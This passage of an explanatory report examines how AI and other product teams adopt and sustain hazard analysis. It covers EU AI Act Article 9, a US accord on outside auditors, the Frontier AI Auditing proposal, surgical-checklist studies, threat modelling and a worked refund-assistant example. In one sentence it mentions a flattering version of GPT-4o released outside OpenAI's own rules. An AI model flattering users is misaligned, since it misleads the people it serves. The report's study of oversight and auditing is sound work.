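The shop first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the tool might rank people lower for gaps in their work history, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The shop then estimates these risks for normal use and for foreseeable misuse, such as a manager rejecting everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications. It adopts measures against the risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to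 test the tool against measurements and thresholds set in advance. For as long as the tool is in use, the shop has to keep the whole process up to date and add what it learns from monitoring to its risk estimates.

Article 9 requires companies to look for hazards, which NHTSA's order didn't, but it lets them choose the method. An FMEA or an STPA would be a good way to comply. A spreadsheet of ten general concerns copied from another product might also pass if nobody reads it closely.

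A lot depends on how a team interprets "reasonably foreseeable". Koopman considered Cruise's accident foreseeable, while Cruise's staff considered it an insane hypothetical. A team that wants a short list of hazards can leave some out by claiming it couldn't have foreseen them.

For most of the listed uses, the company declares its own compliance, and no outsider reads the analysis before the product goes on sale. The authorities can ask for the documents later and fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the shop bought the hiring tool instead of building it, most of these duties would fall on the supplier, which knows much less about how the shop's managers use a ranked list.

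Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and a year later to AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow weren't ready. The delay gives companies time to do an analysis while they can still change the design, though some will presumably postpone the analysis too.

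### The White House accord and outside auditors

The United States has no equivalent of Article 9, and relies on voluntary commitments from the largest companies. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump in September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

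The December steps specify whom the companies must hire and by when, but not what kind of analysis those people should do. A safety team could carry out an STPA of how the company releases models, or it could just compile test results. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to choose auditors. If those standards call for hazard analysis and not only documents, the accord could do more than Article 9 for the companies that build the most powerful models.

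*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that outside experts get secure access to a company's confidential information, check the company's safety claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or self-harm. The last category would probably cover the flattering version of GPT-4o, which fell outside OpenAI's own release rules.

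Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. There, auditors would see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally.

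Two parts of the proposal address the problems with the Nimrod. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example because the product had changed. Auditors would also have to disclose their financial ties to the company, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. QinetiQ was an independent adviser on the Nimrod, but nobody was checking whether it had read the reports.

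Brundage and colleagues' proposal doesn't explicitly require companies to do a hazard analysis. An auditor who compares a company with its own policies will find few gaps if those policies require little, and most companies' published frameworks scored near zero on looking for unfamiliar risks. The comparison with best practice is therefore essential, but the industry would first have to agree that hazard analysis is best practice. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the problems well but also stand to gain from more audits.

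| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Does it require a search for hazards? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order on Cruise | Yes, for two years from September 2024 | No, only reports, measurements and meetings | The regulator |
| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by any method | Usually the company, then the authorities if they ask |
| White House steps of December 2026 | No | Not specified so far | Outside auditors |
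| *Frontier AI Auditing* | No, it is a proposal | Only if auditors treat it as best practice | Outside auditors, with a body to oversee them |

### What the pressure pays for

Uber's records suggest that outside pressure gets companies to fund safety work when ordinary warnings don't. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, so managers could easily blame someone else, and its self-driving unit still had no safety department. After the death and Arizona's suspension of testing, Uber paid for a safety department, experienced managers and a second person in every car. This fits what Martelaro and colleagues heard about regulated fields, where companies do hazard analysis because they have to.

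Losing the right to operate seems to affect a company more than a fine does. Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged $8 million to $12 million, five to eight times the federal fine. But it changed more after losing its California permits, when it stopped driving nationwide and cut 24% of its workforce. The threat of losing permits also gives managers a reason to keep quiet about bad news, though Cruise lost its permits because it kept quiet about the dragging.

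Money and rules don't guarantee that the work gets done properly. Cruise needed state permits, and California had already restricted its fleet after a collision with a fire engine that August. Cruise had a written plan for serious accidents, but staff found it "too manually intensive" and quickly departed from it. A bystander called an ambulance, but neither Cruise nor its contractors seem to have done so. Uber had modelled its drug-testing policy on federal rules, but never tested the operator in the Tempe crash, even afterwards. The Danish company whose medical device needed FDA approval let its developers put off tests to finish new functions. These cases can't show how common such improvising is, because they all went wrong or had visible problems, and regulated companies that test thoroughly rarely attract investigators.

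Whether anyone reviews safety reports affects their quality. NHTSA invites developers of self-driving cars to submit safety self-assessments but doesn't require or evaluate them. According to the NTSB, many of them lack meaningful safety or technical information as a result.

A regulator or auditor could save time by sampling a company's hazard list instead of reading everything. They could pick five hazards at random and ask who assessed each one and what changed as a result. On the Nimrod, 40% of hazards were still open, so the chance that all five would be closed was only about 8% (0.6⁵).

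## What makes a method last in a team?

A regulator can get a company to fill in a form, and a good workshop can get people to try a method, but both effects may wear off. Few researchers have followed teams long enough to find out, and nobody seems to have published a record of an AI product team's hazard analysis over a year or more. Surgery and computer security have better records, because hospitals count deaths and security staff can count the attacks they stop.

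### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

Like a hazard analysis, the surgical safety checklist requires everyone to stop and talk to colleagues from other professions just when they want to get on with the job. With the checklist, though, other people have already worked out the dangers, and the surgical team only confirms aloud that the protections are in place.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon says how much blood the patient might lose, and at the end a nurse confirms the sponge count.

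Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The hospitals had a lot of help. Each needed a local lead and the support of its management, and a data collector worked on the study full-time. The researchers first measured how each hospital was doing and told the local lead where it was weakest. The lead then fitted the checklist into the hospital's routine, which took between a week and a month. The researchers also visited every site.

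Even so, staff followed the checklist only partly. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital no patient got all six, before or after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop in the study. Staff there gave antibiotics at the right time to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. So a team may gain a lot from a half-followed method if it fixes its weakest step, though a hospital with unusually bad figures will also tend to improve by chance.

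The study had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Each hospital's results after the change cover six months at most, starting in the first week of use, so they can't show whether anyone kept up the change for longer.

### The same idea by order in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals in three months before the change and three months after it, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

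Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research group helped develop the checklist, doubts the 98% figure. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he points to the UK, where nearly all hospitals reported adopting the checklist after a similar order, but observers found staff carrying out its critical parts in just 9% of cases. He also thinks that Ontario's hospitals had too little preparation and that three months of data was too little.

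Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who wrote the journal's editorial on the study, agrees about the preparation. In a 2015 interview for AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research (*In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD*), he admits to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists. He argues that their real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which is hard where people treat the surgeon as captain of the ship. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, a hospital audit, cites research in which the most common barrier was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors.

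Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to such critics later that year in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They complained that few people had considered the simplest explanation, that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, for example, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of those most likely to die. But Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients, whether or not staff had followed every step, so this bias probably doesn't explain their result.

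Both sides have a point. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, the rate would have dropped to about 0.36%, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected that. But the data are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. Gawande cites a programme at 74 US veterans' hospitals where deaths fell 18% compared with other hospitals, which is just inside Ontario's range. If Ontario's small fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

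Gawande also understates what Ontario did. He describes a programme without team training or local adaptation, but 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special measure or educational programme, and nine of the 92 that supplied a copy of their checklist had customised it. However, Ontario did not require team training, and nobody independent checked whether teams used the checklist.

| Where | Help with the change | How long researchers followed results | Deaths |
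|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Local lead, management support, training and visits | Up to six months from first use | From 1.5% to 0.8% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | Each hospital made its own arrangements | Three months, starting three months after first use | From 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| 74 US veterans' hospitals | One day of team training | About a year | Down 18% compared with other hospitals |
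| Scotland | Several years of support, with a local champion in every hospital | Three years after full introduction | Down by about 0.06 percentage points a year |

Gawande also gives figures for Scotland, which are the closest thing here to evidence of lasting use. Death rates there had been flat for three years before the programme. Scotland's yearly fall afterwards was no bigger than Ontario's, where deaths also dropped by 0.06 points, over about nine months between the middle of one period and the middle of the other. The fall in Scotland continued, whereas the Ontario study ended six months after each hospital started. Scotland had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

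### Threat modelling in New York

Threat modelling, security's counterpart of hazard analysis, means working out how an attacker or an accident could damage a system and planning how to prevent it. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught a version of it to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of them had used any such method at work before.

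The version they taught comes from military planning. Each person names the one asset that the rest of their job depends on, then lists what it does, what it needs to do that, and what would stop it working. Finally, they list who or what could cause such a failure and plan defences. For the shop's refund assistant, the central asset might be the payment system. It needs an up-to-date refund record, because an old one lets customers claim the same refund twice.

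Participants took a one-hour class, then spent an hour alone with the instructor applying the method to their own work. An analysis took 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They said 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately.

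Staff began carrying out the plans within a week. Thirty days after the training, 20 of the 25 said they used the method regularly, without prompting from the researchers. Over 120 days, the new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to repairs of three weaknesses in public web servers.

The 120-day results show that the defences worked, but not that anyone was still doing threat modelling. A filter keeps blocking attacks even if everyone has forgotten the method that led them to install it. Only the 30-day survey measured use, and it relied on volunteers' own reports. The study also had no comparison group, so staff might have added some of the defences without threat modelling.

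Still, the New York result is much better than the one at Google, where most people who completed a three-day STPA workshop never used the method on their own systems. One likely reason is that everyone in New York left the training with a finished analysis of their own job. Another is that security was already their job, whereas most engineers on a product team have other work to do.

Outside such studies, teams seem to keep threat modelling mostly in a light form. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees described it as widely used, though often without a formal technique. The five who mentioned formal techniques worked in regulated fields such as cars and medicine. People whose customers didn't take security seriously were less likely to do any threat modelling.

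Thool and Brown (2025), in *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD*, saw a team scale back a method almost as soon as they had started using it. The 23-person team managed logins and digital identities for a large organisation, and Thool worked on it for three months. The team wanted automatic security scans, which attack a running website the way an intruder would, and gave the task to one engineer. The first tool couldn't handle pages that relied heavily on JavaScript, so they bought another. They then had no time to deal with all the alerts, and agreed to fix only those of medium or high severity and to scan once a quarter.

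Thool and Brown point out that a quarterly scan conflicts with the agile habit of testing often. But a team that fixes 20 serious alerts every quarter is probably safer than one that receives 200 every week and learns to ignore them. Three months is too short to tell whether the team had found a pace it could keep or was starting to give up.

### Checklists for AI fairness

The closest equivalent in AI concerns fairness. Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2020) interviewed practitioners and designed a fairness checklist with them. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers asked how practitioners found fairness problems, what they wanted from a checklist, what worried them about it, and how it might fit into their organisations. They also recognised that a procedure alone can't settle conflicts between values.

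Deng and colleagues report in their review that in 2020 fairness checklists rarely became part of anyone's daily work. Some practitioners feared that fairness work would turn into box-ticking because they had too little time for it. In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items and building them into the tools and routines they already had. That is progress, but it comes from comparing two studies four years apart, so it doesn't show that any one team kept its checklist. Two of the 2020 checklist's designers also co-wrote the review.

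Rakova and colleagues (2021) studied what organisations need to sustain responsible AI work. According to Deng and colleagues, this and similar research found that responsible AI jobs were fragile and that staff couldn't do the work to the standard they wanted. One of the main ways staff won over managers was to stress long-term benefits, such as customers' trust and fewer legal problems. But Deng and colleagues report that managers persuaded by profit are more likely to settle for superficial compliance.

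### Eight conditions and the evidence for them

People who have introduced these methods recommend much the same conditions, but the evidence is uneven.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help | Veterans' hospitals with team training, compared with other hospitals | Moderate |
| A named owner | Eight hospitals and Scotland, but most Ontario hospitals had one too | Weak |
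| An early finding the team values | New York and Google | Weak |
| A fixed trigger | All the surgical programmes, including those that disappointed | Weak |
| A place in existing tools | Fairness checklists, but no clear benefit in Ontario | Weak and mixed |
| Local examples | Google's teachers, with New York as a partial exception | Weak and mixed |
| Power to delay a release | What practitioners and reviewers say | Opinion only |
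| Credit in performance reviews | What practitioners say | Opinion only |

The evidence is strongest for expert help because the veterans' programme had a comparison group. Leape's favourite example is a Michigan project to reduce infections from tubes placed in large veins. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter promising to take part and to meet the team regularly. The team needed a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and it spent five months on training and collecting data before changing anything. A hospital that agrees to all this is probably keener than average, so the training may explain only part of the project's success. The help in New York was modest: an instructor watched the staff at work for four days, then gave three classes and 25 individual sessions, which took about 28 hours in all.

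In the eight hospitals and in Scotland, the named owner led the change. Ontario's hospitals typically appointed a checklist coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who recorded whether the team had completed the list. A nurse in that position may not feel able to stop a senior surgeon who talks through the pause. On a product team, the owner probably needs to be someone the engineers listen to, or the job will shrink to record-keeping.

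Seeing somebody act on a method's findings may do more to keep people using it than an early finding that surprises them. In New York, 12 of the 25 participants said the analysis showed them something they had never considered. Since 20 were still using the method a month later, at least eight kept using it without reporting such a discovery. One participant was won over after seeing the organisation carry out the plans.

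The surgical checklist has a very good trigger, because every operation has a moment just before the first cut. But the UK hospitals had the same trigger and staff mostly ignored it. New York's staff had no trigger, and most were still using the method after 30 days, though a month is a short time to rely on memory. The identity team used the calendar as its trigger, which is easy to remember but unrelated to when the software changes. A list of changes that call for a review avoids this problem, if somebody checks each release against it.

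Deng and colleagues recommend building the work into product reviews and launch checks, because teams under pressure easily drop anything done separately. This is plausible, but in Ontario results were similar whether hospitals customised their checklist or used a standard one. Only nine hospitals had customised theirs, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Leape suggests a stricter test, that any safety exercise should reduce people's workload. Few hazard analyses would pass, although one that replaces three overlapping forms might.

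Google's teachers found that software engineers lost interest when the examples came from aerospace. The New York instructor avoided local examples so as not to suggest approved answers, and instead used the Galactic Empire from Star Wars and an invented online shop. Participants then analysed their own work. Perhaps the teaching example matters little as long as people soon apply the method to something they are responsible for.

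Only opinion supports the last two conditions. Deng and colleagues report that people who propose delaying a launch often meet resistance from leaders, and that company review boards often lack clear authority. NASA's history shows what can happen when safety staff have little power. None of this shows that a team with the power to delay a launch keeps its method longer. Such a team might even drop the method sooner if every review turned into a fight over the release date.

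Similarly, practitioners say they keep up documentation partly because it counts towards their performance targets. The New York study is a small counterexample. Leaders told staff that taking part would not affect their evaluations, and 20 of the 25 were still using the method after a month. Credit may matter more once the novelty has gone, but rewarding completed analyses risks encouraging quantity over quality.

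### Signs that a method is dying

The share of analyses completed is a poor measure of how well a team is using a method, as the 98% in Ontario and the 9% that observers found in the UK suggest. Some other signs are harder to fake, but each can have an innocent explanation, and nobody seems to have tested whether they predict that a team will give up a method.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
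|---|---|---|
| Copied entries | Compare the worksheet with the previous one | Nothing relevant has changed |
| An analysis dated after the release decision | Put the two dates side by side | An urgent security fix couldn't wait |
| No design changed | List the decisions that the analysis altered | The product was already safe |
| One enthusiast does it all | Count the people who contributed | The method is new and others are still learning |

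Copying is easiest to spot after a change that should have altered the worksheet. If the shop's supplier has replaced the language model since the spring but the score for how often false refunds occur is still 5, somebody may have reused the old worksheet.

When a team begins to drop a safety analysis method, the deadlines for the analyses are likely to slip first, because release pressure leaves less time for whatever work comes last. Someone who writes an analysis after managers have approved the launch already knows which conclusion the managers want. One late analysis means little, but if three out of four are late, managers are deciding on launches without them.

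A team that depends on one enthusiast for its safety analyses can seem successful for years, because the analyses are good and on time, and colleagues praise them without reading them. The team can easily test whether anyone else could do the work by having a colleague run the next analysis while the enthusiast is on holiday.

### Two quarters with the refund assistant

The refund shop (its results are invented, as before) could apply these conditions by making an engineer on the assistant's team the owner of the method. Before the first quarter starts, the head of product would agree to hold any release that needs a review until the review is done, but for no more than two working days. With three reviews a quarter, the delay would total at most six working days. If a review isn't finished in time, the head of product would decide whether to release and write down why.

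In week 1, the owner and three colleagues from payments, support and finance do the 16-hour analysis. An outside expert attends the first meeting. They find the double refund, and the accountant counts 60 of them in the past month, worth £3,600, which gets the managers' attention. The shop starts holding refunds for an hour, and the payment team agrees to write its rule against duplicates.

From then on, the release form includes the yes-or-no screening question. As a result, the owner and people from the other teams do three reviews: the new language model, the higher refund limit and the launch in Ireland. At the end of the quarter, the shop lists what each activity cost and what it changed.

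| Activity | Hours, first quarter | What it changed | Hours, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 16 | One-hour hold and the payment rule | 0 |
| Screening 13 releases | 6.5 | Sent three releases to review | 6.5 |
| Three reviews | 18 | Two safeguards | 18 |
| Checking "no" answers again | 5 | Found one wrong answer | 2 |
| Scoring 40 scenarios out of 1,000 | 10 | Nothing | 0 |
| Weekly half-hour meeting of four people | 26 | Nothing | 0 |
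| Judging 150 refused refunds again | 0 | Not yet started | 7.5 |
| Total | 81.5 | | 34 |

The shop cuts the scoring because the managers chose fixes by cost and never looked at the scores. It also cuts the weekly meeting, where the four people mostly agreed that nothing had happened. The meeting was also the support agent's chance to mention new tricks that customers were trying, so the shop now lets anyone on the support staff ask for a review. The total falls from 81.5 hours to 34, or from 2.6% of the six engineers' time to 1.1%, though some of those hours belong to other departments.

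The payment engineer rechecked four of the ten "no" answers and found one wrong, so the shop spent another three hours rechecking the other six. In the second quarter it goes back to checking four. If two of the ten answers are wrong, a random sample of four will miss both a third of the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence that all ten are right. The chance of missing both three quarters in a row is about 4%.

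The new task in the second quarter checks for wrongly refused refunds, a harm that produces few complaints. Each month, a support agent takes 50 refunds that the assistant refused, judges each one without seeing the assistant's reasons, and counts the disagreements. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. If the agent would have paid six of the 50, the team can compare that count with the next month's.

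The shop measures the payment rule the way New York measured its defences, by counting what it stops. Once the rule is working, the payment system records every duplicate refund it rejects. If it rejects about 60 a month, managers can see the benefit of the first analysis each month. But this count, like the 541 blocked intrusions, will stay high even if the team stops doing analyses.

The shop also tracks how the team carries out its reviews. In the first quarter, the team finished two of the three reviews before the release decision, but it finished the Irish one two days after the launch. In the second quarter, it starts reviews a week earlier and aims to finish all three before the decision. A different engineer takes over as owner for the whole quarter, and the first owner's annual performance review mentions the double refund rather than the number of forms.

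If the second quarter's reviews change nothing and the samples show no problems, the shop could reasonably cut back to the screening and the checks of "no" answers, which take 8.5 hours a quarter. It should then write down what would restart the reviews, such as a new tool for the assistant or a wrong payment that nobody predicted.
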